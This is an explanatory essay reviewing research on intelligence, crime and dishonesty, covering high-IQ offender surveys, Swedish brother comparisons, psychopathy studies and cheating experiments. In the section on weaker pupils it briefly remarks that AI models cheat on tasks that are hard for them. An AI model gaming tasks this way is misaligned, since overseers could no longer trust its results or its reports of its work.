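The best-known evidence for the opposite pattern comes from the criminologist James Oleson. In *Criminal Genius* (2016), he compared 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7 to 756 people with an average of 115.4, asking both groups about 72 offences ranging from abusing privileges at work to homicide. The high-IQ group reported higher rates for 50 of the 72. *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) found that this group reported more violent offences and more arrests for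 them, but fewer convictions.

Most of the high-IQ group belonged to a private society that admits only people with scores in the top 0.1%. The rest were students at elite universities and prisoners in the United States and Britain with IQs of at least 130. The comparison group was made up of students on a distance-learning course and included no prisoners. Including prisoners in only the high-IQ group raises that group's crime rate. Oleson also surveyed one group in 1997 and the other in 2004, and had to estimate some IQ scores from information such as education and occupation.

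The participants chose to take part. People who join a high-IQ society may differ from other intelligent people, and those who also return a long questionnaire about their crimes may differ even more. Monk-Turner, Oleson and colleagues (2006), in *Gender Disparity in Criminal Offenses Among Persons of High IQ*, sent a questionnaire covering 72 offences to 580 students at elite universities, and only 133 replied. Both students with no offences to report and students with many to hide may have thrown it away.

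Offenders may also exaggerate their crimes. Quartz's *Why do highly intelligent people commit crimes* reports that one of the people Oleson interviewed claimed more than a dozen unsolved murders. Oleson and Chappell report that IQ correlated with the number of homicides among offenders, and because homicide is so rare, one such claim could greatly affect that result. Invented crimes would also produce the low rate of convictions per offence that seems to show skill at evading the police, because they add offences but no convictions.

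Even if every answer was true, the study provides little evidence about how offending differs between people with IQs of 85 and 115, because it compares very high scorers with people who were well above average. Most of the fall in crime in the conscript studies occurs between those two scores. Oleson calls the results preliminary. Joseph Schwartz, whose Finnish study found a slight rise in offending in the top category, told Quartz that crime at that level was still "much, much lower" than among people with very low scores.

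### Fraud, tax evasion and computer crime

White-collar crime is the type of crime one would most expect intelligent people to commit more often than others do. Records of it are also likely to be the least complete, because the victim of a well-executed fraud, unlike the victim of an assault, may never find out about it.

The figures are hard to interpret because intelligence also helps people get jobs that give them the opportunity to offend. For example, if 200 of every 1,000 high scorers manage company money and 5% of those managers steal some, there are ten embezzlers. If only 20 of every 1,000 low scorers have such jobs and 10% of them steal, there are two. There are then five times as many embezzlers among the high scorers, although high scorers who manage money are half as likely to steal it. Tax evasion raises the same difficulty, because an employee whose employer deducts tax from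 their pay has less to misreport than a business owner. A fair test of the tendency to offend would compare people of different intelligence in the same position.

Oleson's survey does not do that. The share of people who had ever committed a white-collar offence rose by about three percentage points for every ten IQ points. The offences included misreporting on tax forms, manipulating accounts and trading on privileged information, but also copying copyrighted material and forging someone's signature. The trend may also partly reflect the sample, because nearly everyone at the top of the IQ range came from the high-IQ group and everyone at the bottom came from the students, who may have had fewer years to file tax returns or manage investments.

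*High tech crime, high intellectual crime?*, by Schiks, van de Weijer and Leukfeldt, is a somewhat better study and covers computer crime. It compared 143 people whom the Dutch police had caught for cybercrime with 143 other offenders and 143 non-offenders of the same age, sex and country of birth. On the CITO test, which Dutch children take at the end of primary school, the cybercriminals had scored higher than the other offenders but lower than the non-offenders. So skilled crime seems to attract abler offenders than other crime does, as the old prison studies of fraud suggested, but not offenders who are abler than the general population. However, the study only included cybercriminals whom the police had caught, so it may have missed the best hackers.

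This is very little evidence for judging a whole class of crime. It is equally reasonable to believe that high scorers commit less violence but more tax fraud, or that they commit less of both.

### A null result among soldiers

*Low intellectual ability does not predict violent crime* covers 79 members of the American military who were facing criminal charges. It compares the intelligence scores of violent suspects only with those of other suspects, so it has no bearing on whether intelligent people offend less.

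The study is also too small to give a firm answer. Even if the two groups were the same size, a study of 79 people would miss a true gap of six IQ points more than half the time. PsyPost's *People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores* describes a much larger analysis, which combined data on 1,860 violent people and 3,888 non-violent people and found lower IQ scores in the violent group.

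### The brilliant psychopath

Fictional criminals, such as Hannibal Lecter, are often both geniuses and psychopaths. Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, impulsiveness and a talent for manipulation. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book was an influential early description of psychopathy, listed "good intelligence" among its features.

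Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, combined the available studies and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. If both follow a bell curve, the most psychopathic tenth of people would have an average IQ of about 98. About 1.7% of them would still have an IQ above 130, compared with 2.3% of the general population.

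The overall figure combines traits that relate to intelligence in different ways. Intelligence was positively related to the interpersonal side of psychopathy, such as charm and manipulation, and negatively related to the emotional side, such as callousness and lack of empathy. This gives some support to the smooth-talker part of the stereotype, though manipulative people aren't necessarily skilled liars. Antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based much more on behaviour, had a stronger negative correlation with intelligence (−0.13).

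Detection may have affected even these numbers. Psychologists designed one of the most popular psychopathy tests for use with prisoners, and prisons hold only the psychopaths who were caught. An earlier meta-analysis that left out prisoners, psychiatric patients and children found no association between psychopathy and intelligence.

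## Separating intelligence from family background, schooling and temperament

Differences in detection are too small to explain the whole Swedish gap, so low scorers probably do commit more violent crime. Their lower intelligence may not be the reason, however, because parents, schooling and temperament can all affect both test scores and offending. Researchers have tried to remove these influences by adjusting for them statistically, comparing brothers, and studying changes in school-leaving laws.

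### Which variables to adjust for

Adjusting for family income in effect means comparing people whose families earned similar amounts. This is sensible if poverty both lowers test scores and leads to crime, because income is then a confounder. But it is a mistake to adjust for a mediator, a step on the path from intelligence to behaviour. Suppose a boy with low ability fails at school, stops attending and starts stealing. His failure at school is part of how low ability led to crime, so comparing only boys with equal grades removes that part and makes the total effect of intelligence look too small.

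Adjusting for a mediator can also create a link where none existed. Imagine 200 children with high ability and 200 with low ability. In each group, half have supportive parents and half have neglectful ones. Ability has no effect on crime, but 10% of the children with supportive parents offend, compared with 20% of those with neglectful parents. The offending rate is therefore 15% in both ability groups.

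Now suppose that a child does well at school if he has either high ability or supportive parents. The low-ability children who do well all have supportive parents, so 10% of them offend. High-ability children do well whether or not their parents are supportive, so 15% of them offend. Among successful pupils, high ability therefore seems to raise the offending rate by half, although it has no effect on offending.

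Several studies have found that the link between IQ and delinquency weakens after adjustment for school performance, and some researchers conclude that low IQ leads to crime through failure at school. Frisell and colleagues caution that this adjustment gives a biased result unless the whole association between school performance and delinquency is causal, which they think unlikely.

A variable can be both a confounder and a mediator. A boy's grades at 12 partly resulted from his ability at 6, but they also affected how much he learned by 18, when the Swedish army tested him. The estimate is biased whether or not researchers adjust for such a variable.

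### Whether bad behaviour lowers test scores

If truancy or a lack of effort lowers badly behaved boys' test scores, the link between intelligence and crime runs partly in reverse.

One way to check is to test children before they are old enough to offend. *Assessing Patterns of Anti-Social and Risky Behaviour in the Millennium Cohort Study* (O'Connell, 2023) describes the small Swedish study that measured IQ at age three. Those who became frequent offenders by 30 had an average IQ of 88, compared with 101 for non-offenders, and the link held after the researchers allowed for social class. Missed lessons cannot explain the lower scores, because the children were tested before they were old enough to play truant.

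However, difficult behaviour also starts early. Frisell and colleagues point out that low IQ is already linked to conduct disorder, a persistent pattern of aggression and rule-breaking in childhood, before children reach school age. An unruly three-year-old may score poorly on a test because he won't sit still.

Tests in adolescence are harder to interpret. *Neuropsychological Tests Predicting Persistent Male Delinquency* followed several hundred New Zealand boys from age 13 to 18. Low scores at 13 predicted later delinquency in police records, court records and self-reports. But this link was specific to delinquency that begins before 13, so these boys were already offending when they took the tests.

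### The dispute over the Pittsburgh boys

Lynam, Moffitt and Stouthamer-Loeber (1993), in *Explaining the relation between IQ and delinquency*, tested competing explanations for the link using data on 13-year-old boys from the Pittsburgh study. The link remained after they adjusted for race, social class and how motivated the boys seemed during the test. They found no support for a shared cause or for delinquency lowering the scores, and concluded that low IQ leads to delinquency. The effect operated through poor performance at school among Black boys, but not among white boys.

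Block's *In the relation between IQ, impulsivity, and delinquency* (1995) challenged this interpretation, and Lynam and Moffitt (1995) replied in *Delinquency and impulsivity and IQ*. As the titles indicate, the exchange centered on impulsiveness, the tendency to act without thinking.

Impulsiveness could help explain the link between low test scores and offending in two ways. An impulsive boy may blurt out the first answer that occurs to him and score below his real ability, and he may also hit people without thinking. In that case, impulsiveness is a confounder, and researchers should adjust for it. Alternatively, a boy with low ability may act impulsively because he finds it harder to foresee the consequences. Impulsiveness is then a mediator, and adjusting for it would hide part of the effect of intelligence. In both cases impulsive boys would have lower scores and offend more, so researchers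 cannot tell the two apart using measurements taken at a single age.

The adjustment for test motivation is also limited by how accurately motivation was measured. An observer can see a boy stare out of the window but may miss one who quietly guesses. Duckworth, Quinn, Lynam and colleagues (2011) note in *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* that IQ tests are widely assumed to measure people at their best. But if some boys do not try, their scores partly reflect their attitude to authority, which could easily be related to delinquency.

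Later work on the Pittsburgh boys suggests that impulsiveness is linked to delinquency and is not just a proxy for low IQ. In *Inhibition deficits of serious delinquent boys of low intelligence*, 39 of the 60 low-IQ boys were serious delinquents (65%), compared with 149 of the 368 other boys (40%). The low-IQ serious delinquents were the most impulsive group and had committed more delinquent acts than the other serious delinquents.

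*Findings from the Pittsburgh Youth Study* (Loeber, Menting and colleagues, 2012) covers 422 boys whose intelligence and impulsiveness on mental tasks were measured at about age 12. Impulsiveness predicted offending among boys with high IQs but not among boys with low IQs. If impulsiveness fully explained the link between IQ and crime, it should have predicted offending in both groups. However, it could also have failed to predict offending in the low-IQ group because that group was small or because the boys in it were all similarly impulsive.

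### Comparing Swedish brothers

Adjusting for measured background made almost no difference in Sweden. When Frisell and colleagues allowed for family income, living with a single mother, and the size of the town where the boy grew up, the coefficient moved only from −0.19 to −0.18 per stanine point. But these measures are crude. Income, for example, was one parent's earnings in the 1970 or 1975 census, and the registers contained nothing about how parents treated their sons.

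Comparing siblings, or AI models built from the same base, removes the influences they share, even if nobody has measured them. Brothers who score 4 and 6 have the same parents and usually the same home, so these shared influences cannot explain why one has a violent conviction and the other does not. The researchers added each pair's average score to the probit model. The coefficient on a man's own score then shows how his risk changes as he scores above or below that average. Pairs with identical scores contribute nothing to this coefficient.

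The study covered 119,195 pairs of full brothers, about 9,000 pairs of half-brothers raised together and 12,574 pairs of half-brothers raised apart. The link weakened more among brothers who shared more of their upbringing:

| Pairs | Correlation between brothers' scores | Coefficient without pairing | Coefficient within pairs | Within-pair coefficient expected from test error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
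| Half-brothers raised apart | 0.24 | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.17 to −0.16 |
| Half-brothers raised together | 0.33 | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.17 to −0.16 |
| Full brothers | 0.49 | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.17 to −0.14 |

The coefficient shrinks by nearly half within pairs, from −0.19 to −0.10. Family background accounts for only part of that drop, because errors in the test also shrink the within-pair coefficient.

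### Correcting for errors in the test

Suppose two brothers' test scores differ by two points. Part of that difference may be luck, because one slept badly or guessed well. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the ability they share, but not the luck, which affects each brother's score separately. Luck therefore makes up a larger share of the differences between brothers than of those between unrelated men.

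A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences. If the reliability is 0.9, error makes up 10% of the variation among all men but about 20% of the variation within pairs of full brothers. If it is 0.8, the figures are 20% and 39%. Suppose that intelligence really does cause the whole association and family background plays no part. The expected coefficient within pairs is then:

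expected coefficient = b × (R − s) / (R × (1 − s))

Here b is the coefficient without pairing, R is the reliability and s is the correlation between brothers' scores. For full brothers, b is −0.19 and s is 0.49. A reliability of 0.9 gives −0.19 × 0.41 / 0.459 = −0.17, and a reliability of 0.8 gives −0.14.

Test error cannot explain the whole drop to the observed coefficient of −0.10 (confidence interval −0.11 to −0.09). For that, the test's reliability would have to be between 0.6 and 0.7, but retests on the army's previous version suggest it was at least 0.8. The link was also weaker than error alone predicts among half-brothers raised together, but not among those raised apart. Frisell and colleagues infer that brothers who grow up together share something that affects both their scores and their risk of conviction.

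By the same formula, a perfect test would give a coefficient between −0.21 and −0.24 among all men and between −0.12 and −0.16 within pairs of full brothers. About 60–70% of the association would therefore remain after removing what full brothers share, compared with 53% before the correction.

Researchers who don't correct for measurement error can easily find family effects that do not exist. In *Familial confounding or measurement error*, Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024) simulated sibling studies in which a trait caused an outcome and family background had no effect on the link. When the siblings' scores correlated at 0.4, measurement reliability was 0.7 and each study had 2,000 sibling pairs, about 90% of the studies produced statistically significant evidence of family confounding.

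Bigger samples make this mistake more likely because they can make a small bias statistically significant. Using identical twins doesn't easily solve the problem, because they are so alike that measurement error can make up much of the difference between them. With a correlation of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.9, about 80% of the simulated twin studies gave the wrong answer. For the Swedish estimate, the researchers avoided this mistake by comparing it with the value they expected from measurement error, rather than with the coefficient for all men.

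Test error may also help explain why two earlier sibling studies found no significant link. A 1936 study compared each of 105 delinquents with a sibling of the same sex, and a 1995 study used 411 London twins aged 13. Both were small, and test errors would have made a real effect within families even harder to detect.

A coefficient of −0.10 still implies a noticeable difference in convictions. If 5.5% of men with an average score have a violent conviction, the probit model gives these rates:

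- two stanine points below the average: Φ(−1.60 + 0.20) = Φ(−1.40), or 8.1%
- two stanine points above the average: Φ(−1.60 − 0.20) = Φ(−1.80), or 3.6%

Within families, the men with lower scores are a little over twice as likely to have a conviction, whereas the coefficient for all men implies they would be more than four times as likely. If the test were perfectly accurate, the ratio within families would be higher, roughly 2.7 to 3.8.

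### What brothers do not share

The remaining link does not prove that low intelligence causes violence, because brothers can differ in their friends, teachers, illnesses and injuries. If a head injury lowers one brother's test score and shortens his temper, his case will seem to show that low intelligence leads to violence.

Comparing brothers can even make this kind of confounding worse. Brothers usually have similar scores, so if a pair's scores are very different, it is more likely that something unusual happened to one of them. Frisell and colleagues explain that the effect depends on how alike brothers are in the confounder. Full brothers' test scores correlate at 0.49, so comparing them reduces confounding by factors that correlate more strongly than that between brothers and increases confounding by factors that correlate less strongly.

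Full brothers share about half of the genes that vary between people, so direct genetic effects correlate at about 0.5 between them, almost the same as the correlation between their test scores. On this analysis, comparing full siblings removes almost none of the genetic confounding, although researchers often say it removes half. If the same genes make a man both impulsive and poor at tests, the −0.10 still includes their influence. It also includes any tendency of the police to catch the less able brother more often.

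Other flaws could make the coefficient too small. Gustavson and colleagues note that comparing siblings also removes the effect of mediators that siblings share. If one boy's failure at school contributes to his parents' divorce and the divorce harms both sons, that part of the effect cancels out. Siblings also influence each other. A boy who gets into fights may draw his brother into them, which makes their records more alike than their scores would predict.

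It is also unclear what the brothers share that weakens the link. Frisell and colleagues suggest parenting, including intellectual stimulation, neglect and abuse. Full brothers raised apart might have helped to separate upbringing from genes, but there were only 930 such pairs, and the confidence interval for their coefficient of −0.14 (−0.21 to −0.07) was too wide to separate the two.

### Family income

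Poverty may not be what matters, though it is the most obvious thing that brothers share. Sariaslan, Mikkonen and colleagues (2021), in *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, followed 650,680 people born in Finland between 1986 and 1996. For each extra $15,000 of family income when a child was 15, the risk of a later arrest for violent crime was 23% lower.

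The researchers then compared siblings. A family's income changes over time, so siblings born in different years reach 15 at different levels of family income. Among siblings, the link between family income and violent crime disappeared, whether the researchers used income at age 15, at age 1, 5 or 10, or the average across all four ages. An earlier Swedish study of convictions for violent crime had found the same thing.

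Siblings' family incomes correlated at between 0.71 and 0.80, so errors in the income figures would have weakened the link here too, but probably would not have removed it. At a correlation of 0.80 and a reliability of 0.9, the formula for test error suggests that the 23% reduction should have shrunk to about 14%.

A more serious limitation is that siblings whose parents are poor throughout their childhood differ little in family income. The study is therefore good evidence that a few richer or poorer years make little difference to violent crime, but weaker evidence about lifelong poverty. Its result fits the Swedish finding that adjusting for income barely changes the link between intelligence and violence. Income may mostly be a marker of other things about the parents, such as their own abilities and temperament.

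### Restlessness and ADHD

Researchers can also examine temperament through attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a condition marked by restlessness, distraction and impulsiveness. In *Association of intellectual disability with violent and sexual crime and victimization*, Latvala, Tideman and colleagues (2023) studied 1.2 million people born in Sweden between 1980 and 1991, of whom 16,855 had an intellectual disability. Among men with a mild intellectual disability, 30.4% of those who also had ADHD had been convicted of a violent crime by age 34, compared with 8.9% of those with neither ADHD nor autism.

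Men who had an intellectual disability but not autism or ADHD were no more likely to be convicted of a violent crime than men with none of these conditions. The same was true of those who had autism but not ADHD. Men with both an intellectual disability and ADHD were more likely to be convicted. This suggests that ADHD largely explains why earlier studies found more violence among men with intellectual disabilities.

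The pattern was different for women and for sexual crimes. Women with a mild intellectual disability but no autism or ADHD had a higher risk of violent convictions than women with none of the three conditions, though undiagnosed ADHD or autism might account for some of this. Women who had a mild intellectual disability and also autism or ADHD had higher rates still. Men with a mild intellectual disability had more convictions for sexual crimes whether or not they had ADHD, and this link remained when the researchers compared brothers.

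The result for violent men may not apply to the rest of the population. Closer supervision may leave these men fewer chances to offend, as it may for the lowest-scoring Finnish conscripts. The study also counted ADHD diagnoses made at any time, including after a conviction, so trouble with the police may have led to some of the diagnoses. Nor does the study explain why men with an IQ of 90 tend to be more violent than men with an IQ of 110.

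The Millennium Cohort Study, which has followed British children born around 2000, covers that middle range. O'Connell analysed the answers of about 10,000 of them at age 17. They reported privately, on a tablet, whether they had done any of 23 things, including smoking, shoplifting, betting, punching someone and being arrested. Cognitive ability had almost no correlation with the number of items they reported (0.03). The correlations were much stronger for hyperactivity (0.25) and for agreeableness, the tendency to be kind and cooperative (−0.18).

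After O'Connell adjusted for personality, hyperactivity, sex and social background, teenagers whose ability was one standard deviation higher reported about 6% more items. Counting only antisocial acts, such as theft, vandalism and violence, they reported about 9% more. The raw correlation was already close to zero, so the adjustment doesn't explain why more able teenagers didn't report fewer items.

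The list of behaviours explains part of the difference from the conscript studies. Much of it was drinking, drugs and gambling, and it left out anything that fewer than 1% of the teenagers had done, including most serious violence. The sample had also shrunk from 18,819 children to 10,757, and teenagers in trouble are probably harder to keep in a study. O'Connell suggests that intelligence matters more for whether people keep offending as adults than for whether they misbehave at 17. That would fit the Swedish data, which cover men into their thirties and forties.

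The British data also count against impulsiveness as a general explanation. Hyperactivity predicted misbehaviour, but its correlation with cognitive ability was only −0.01, and a trait unrelated to ability cannot explain a link between ability and crime. However, the teenagers rated their own hyperactivity on five short questions, a much cruder measure than a diagnosis. Impulsiveness may well explain much of the male violence associated with intellectual disability, but there is less evidence that it explains the link between ability and crime among people with ordinary scores.

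### Extra years of school

Changes in schooling laws come closer to an experiment. When a government raises the school-leaving age, some children stay in school longer only because they were born a year later or live in a district that changed its rules sooner. Their families and temperaments should be much the same as those of children who just missed the change.

*The Effect of Education on Crime* (Lochner and Moretti, 2004) used changes in American states' compulsory schooling laws and found that extra schooling reduced arrests and imprisonment. *The Effect of Education on Criminal Convictions and Incarceration* (Hjalmarsson, Holmlund and Lindquist, 2015) studied a Swedish reform that lengthened compulsory schooling. An extra year of schooling reduced men's chance of conviction by 6.7% and of imprisonment by 15.5%.

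Schooling also raises intelligence scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated a gain of one to five IQ points for each extra year of education. But staying at school leads to qualifications and better-paid jobs too, changes whom teenagers spend time with, and keeps them in a classroom for much of the day. To isolate the effect of intelligence on rule-breaking, a school reform would have to raise test scores without changing any of these things.

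The size of the effect also does not show whether schooling reduces crime by raising IQ. If IQ points gained at school had the same effect as IQ differences between Swedish brothers, a gain of one to five points would lower the rate of violent convictions by about 3–13%. The 6.7% fall in convictions of all kinds is within that range, but better wages or less idle time could have produced a fall of the same size.

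## Observing who cheats at school, at work and in experiments

Researchers can give people a chance to cheat and measure what they do, which avoids relying on the police or on people's memories. The offences are much pettier than assault or burglary, but everyone in the study gets the same opportunity to commit them.

### Cheating at school

In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested more than 10,000 American children for cheating, lying and stealing. In one test, they collected pupils' answer papers, secretly recorded the answers, and returned the papers for the pupils to mark themselves. A pupil who changed an answer had cheated. In another, children had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, so an implausibly good score meant they had peeped.

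Brighter children cheated less in Hartshorne and May's deception tests. *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth* (Ruffle and Tobol, 2016) quotes their best estimate of the correlation between intelligence and deception, which was between −0.50 and −0.60. This is far stronger than the usual correlation of −0.20 between IQ and crime, but it describes "a theoretical combination of all of our deception tests", which no child took. Children who cheated on one test often behaved honestly on the next, and results on different tests typically correlated at only about 0.2, so a single test is a poor guide to a child's general honesty. The correlation between a single test and intelligence would be the estimate for the theoretical combination multiplied by the square root of 0.2, which gives between −0.22 and −0.27.

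Paulhus and Dubois's meta-analysis, *The Link Between Cognitive Ability and Scholastic Cheating* (2015), found almost the same figure. It combined 22 estimates and produced a correlation of −0.21, according to Cuadrado, Salgado and Moscoso's *Individual differences and counterproductive academic behaviors in high school*.

A later meta-analysis by Cuadrado and colleagues covered a wider range of misconduct, including truancy and deliberately low effort, and found that it had a correlation of −0.19 with intelligence. The correlation was −0.26 for traditional intelligence tests, −0.13 for university admissions tests such as the SAT, and 0.04 for tests of fluid ability (reasoning about unfamiliar problems). The last figure is evidence against the idea that reasoning ability alone keeps students honest.

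Cuadrado and colleagues found almost no link between general cognitive ability and self-reported cheating among 232 Spanish pupils, most of them 17 or 18. The correlation was −0.02, or −0.04 after correcting for measurement error and the sample's narrow range of ability. The confidence interval for the corrected figure ran from −0.22 to 0.14, which just includes a link of the usual size. Personality predicted cheating much better, with corrected correlations of −0.38 for conscientiousness and 0.43 for extraversion.

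### Whether weaker pupils have more to gain

Weaker pupils may cheat more because they have more to gain. On a 20-question test, a pupil who knows 19 of the answers can gain one mark by cheating, while a pupil who knows eight can gain 12. Even if both are equally willing to cheat, the second will probably look less honest. The same problem arises when AI models cheat on tasks that are hard for them.

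*Counterproductive Academic Behaviors and Academic Performance* (Salgado, Cuadrado and Moscoso, 2022) explains why students cheat using prospect theory, which says that people avoid risks when they expect to gain and take them when they expect to lose. A student who expects to pass has little reason to risk getting caught, but one who expects to fail may think the risk worth taking. Salgado and colleagues expect intelligent students to feel less tempted because they are likely to succeed without cheating.

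Salgado and colleagues' meta-analysis covered 127,269 students and found a correlation of −0.40 between misconduct and academic performance. Truancy probably accounts for some of this, since missing lessons lowers grades. The link with intelligence was weaker, at −0.20 in a model that also included personality. They also cite a 1998 review by Bernard Whitley, in which misconduct had a correlation of −0.16 with students' average grades and −0.36 with their scores on laboratory tasks. This difference is consistent with people cheating mostly on tasks they are doing badly at.

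To test only willingness to cheat, a researcher needs a task on which everyone does about equally badly. Siniver, Tobol and Yaniv (2017), in *Do Higher Achievers Cheat Less?*, came close to such a task with 125 economics students in Israel. The students took a multiple-choice quiz on the capitals of 16 countries, such as Turkmenistan and Eritrea, and the ten top scorers would get five extra points on their course grade. The rules forbade phones and laptops, but the supervisor pretended to be busy with his own phone. Two months later the students took the same quiz under strict supervision.

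Their average fell from 9.7 correct answers to 4.9. They would have averaged 4 by guessing, so hardly anyone knew the capitals, and nearly everyone could gain about the same number of marks by cheating.

Students whose university grades were ten points higher gained about four more answers by cheating. The university entrance exam was the closest thing in the study to an intelligence test. Students who scored above 600 on it gained about five more answers by cheating than those who scored between 500 and 550, even after adjustment for sex and for grades at school and university.

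Better search skills probably don't explain this. Only five students got three to five more answers right in the first round than in the second, while 60 got at least six more right, so the students who cheated usually did it effectively. Siniver and colleagues think high achievers are more strongly motivated to keep up their results. The competition may have added to this motivation, because a prize for the top ten probably appeals most to students who are used to ranking there. The researchers argue, however, that five points could save a weak student from failing the course.

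The link is also unusually strong for a single act of dishonesty. University grades and sex together accounted for 54% of the variation in cheating, which implies a correlation of more than 0.7. A result this strong needs replicating before it can outweigh the meta-analyses, but it does show that the usual pattern could depend on weaker students having more to gain.

Discover Magazine's *overachievers are more likely to cheat on tests* seems to support the same conclusion. It describes students who altered their marked exams and then asked for a higher mark. More than 60% of them already had a score above 80%. This figure means little unless we know how many of their classmates also scored above 80%. Strong students may also be more likely to ask for a regrade.

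### Misconduct at work

Studies of employees have produced conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between General Mental Ability and Nontask Performance* (Gonzalez-Mulé, Mount and Oh, 2014) combined 35 estimates and found almost no correlation (−0.02) between cognitive ability and counterproductive work behaviour, which includes theft, sabotage and bullying. Such studies usually rely on ratings by supervisors, colleagues or the employees themselves.

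Dilchert, Ones and colleagues (2007), in *Cognitive Ability Predicts Objectively Measured Counterproductive Work Behaviors*, used formal records instead. They followed people who had taken a cognitive test when applying for law enforcement jobs. Those with lower scores later had more recorded incidents, such as property destruction or physical violence. Education level did not predict these incidents.

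Ratings and records both miss some rule-breaking. Supervisors see little of what employees do wrong, and employees may not admit it. More intelligent officers, like more intelligent offenders, may have cleaner records partly because they are caught less often.

Ratings and records also tend to cover different acts. Questionnaires ask about much petty misbehaviour, such as taking long breaks, whereas an incident usually has to be fairly serious before anyone writes it up. In San Diego, IQ was half as strongly related to minor offences as to serious ones. Intelligent employees may therefore take as many long breaks as their colleagues but be less likely to hit someone.

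Hiring may weaken the link in both kinds of study. An employer who selects by test score never employs the lowest scorers, and anyone hired despite a low score probably had another strength, such as a reputation for reliability.

### Rolling a die in private

Intelligence doesn't help anyone roll a six, so a die gives everyone the same need to cheat. In a method devised by the economists Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi, participants roll a die where nobody can see it, report the number, and receive more money for higher numbers. The researcher cannot tell whether any particular person lied, because someone who reports a six may really have rolled one. But a fair die averages 3.5, so in a large group:

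average report ≈ 3.5 + average number of points added by lying

Luck matters less as the group grows. If n people all tell the truth, their average will fall within 3.35/√n of 3.5 about 95% of the time. For 200 people, that means between 3.26 and 3.74. An average of 4.2 in a group of that size is almost certainly due to lying.

Ruffle and Tobol tried this with 427 Israeli soldiers in their first year of compulsory service. Each point on the die let a soldier leave the base half an hour earlier on Thursday. The median soldier would have paid 30 shekels for half an hour, even though soldiers earned only 300 to 700 shekels a month.

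The researchers also obtained the soldiers' army entrance scores, which combine psychological and cognitive tests with school records and, for men, an interview. The 221 soldiers who scored below 52, the cut-off for officer training, reported an average of 4.21. The 206 who scored 52 or more reported an average of 3.5, which is the average expected from honest reports.

The lower-scoring soldiers had therefore awarded themselves an average of about 21 extra minutes. A lie could add at most five points, so unless they were unusually lucky, at least one in seven of them lied. Across all the soldiers, each extra point on the entrance score was associated with a report 0.13 points lower. This is equivalent to a correlation of about −0.20, the same as the usual figure for IQ and crime.

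Ruffle and Tobol then repeated the experiment in a Jerusalem shopping mall with 156 civilians who had finished their military service. The civilians received ten shekels, or about $2.60, for each point. The correlation between their old entrance scores and their reports was stronger this time, at roughly −0.4.

The civilians also took two tests of cognitive ability. One was a 12-question version of Raven's matrices, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. The other was the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three questions with tempting wrong answers. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shekels together, and the bat costs 100 shekels more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 shekels, but it costs 5. The more of these questions people answered correctly, the lower the numbers they reported:

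| Correct answers out of three | Civilians | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 4.93 | 41.5% |
| 1 | 49 | 4.29 | 18.4% |
| 2 | 40 | 3.85 | 17.5% |
| 3 | 26 | 3.31 | 7.7% |

Higher scores on each test predicted more honesty when the researchers analyzed the two tests together. Each extra correct answer on Raven's matrices went with a report 0.28 points lower, and each extra correct answer on the Cognitive Reflection Test went with a report 0.29 points lower.

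By contrast, asking people how honest they were did not help predict their behaviour. Civilians who claimed that they always told the truth reported numbers much like everyone else's, and 18% of participants contradicted themselves when the researchers asked the question twice in different words. Questions about specific acts may work better. Ruffle and Tobol cite an online experiment by David Hugh-Jones in which people who admitted to acts such as dodging a fare or inventing information on a job application were also more dishonest in a coin-flip task and a quiz. This is some evidence that such tasks reflect behaviour outside the laboratory.

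Ruffle and Tobol suggest that more able people think about more than the immediate reward. The benefit of a false report is obvious, but the drawbacks, such as seeing oneself as a cheat, take some thought to notice. More able people may also recognise more quickly that the task is a test of honesty and follow the usual social rule. On this account, they could cheat more than others when the drawbacks are obvious and the gains are hidden, because they would be better at spotting the gains.

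The experiments do not show that intelligence itself makes people more honest. Among the civilians, the link remained after the researchers adjusted for income, employment and education, including whether a parent had a degree, but they did not compare siblings. The Cognitive Reflection Test also partly measures whether people resist their first impulse, so temperament could explain some of the link, as it could for crime.

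### Modest lies and other explanations

Clever participants may have lied more carefully. Someone who rolls a one might claim a four, expecting a six to look suspicious.

If the abler soldiers had done this, their average should have been above 3.5, and it wasn't. However, only 12% of them reported a six, compared with the 17% expected by chance. Comrades could see who left the base three hours early, so a few soldiers may have rolled a six and reported a lower number to avoid looking dishonest. This could have cancelled out some small lies in the other direction.

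The civilian results are more consistent with modest lying. Among the 88 people who got 11 or 12 questions right on Raven's matrices, 25 reported a four and six reported a two. An honest group would report about 15 of each. Honest rolls would produce a distribution this uneven less than 1% of the time, so some of these people probably rolled a low number and reported a middling one.

Even so, they gained much less from lying than the others did. Their average report was 3.7, compared with 5.0 among the 40 people with nine or fewer correct answers. The high scorers each took about 2 shekels more than honest rolls would have earned, and the low scorers about 15 more.

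Ruffle and Tobol also considered whether soldiers were rewarding or punishing the army for the scores it had given them. When the researchers asked 217 soldiers for their scores, most either did not know them or guessed wrong. The soldiers' true scores predicted what they reported, but their beliefs about their scores did not.

Another possibility was that future officers were protecting their reputations. This cannot explain the civilian results, because the civilians had left the army and received their cash from strangers.

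Fear of getting caught is harder to rule out. Ruffle and Tobol mention that some participants may have suspected a hidden camera. The civilians' questionnaire promised anonymity but asked for their national identity number. Anyone alert enough to notice this before reporting the roll had a reason to be careful, so caution may explain part of the more able participants' apparent honesty.

### Experiments with different results

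*The Dark Side of Creativity* (Gino and Ariely, 2012) reported that creative people were more dishonest. According to Ruffle and Tobol, one of the paper's five studies also measured intelligence with the Cognitive Reflection Test and a vocabulary test, and neither score was significantly related to dishonesty.

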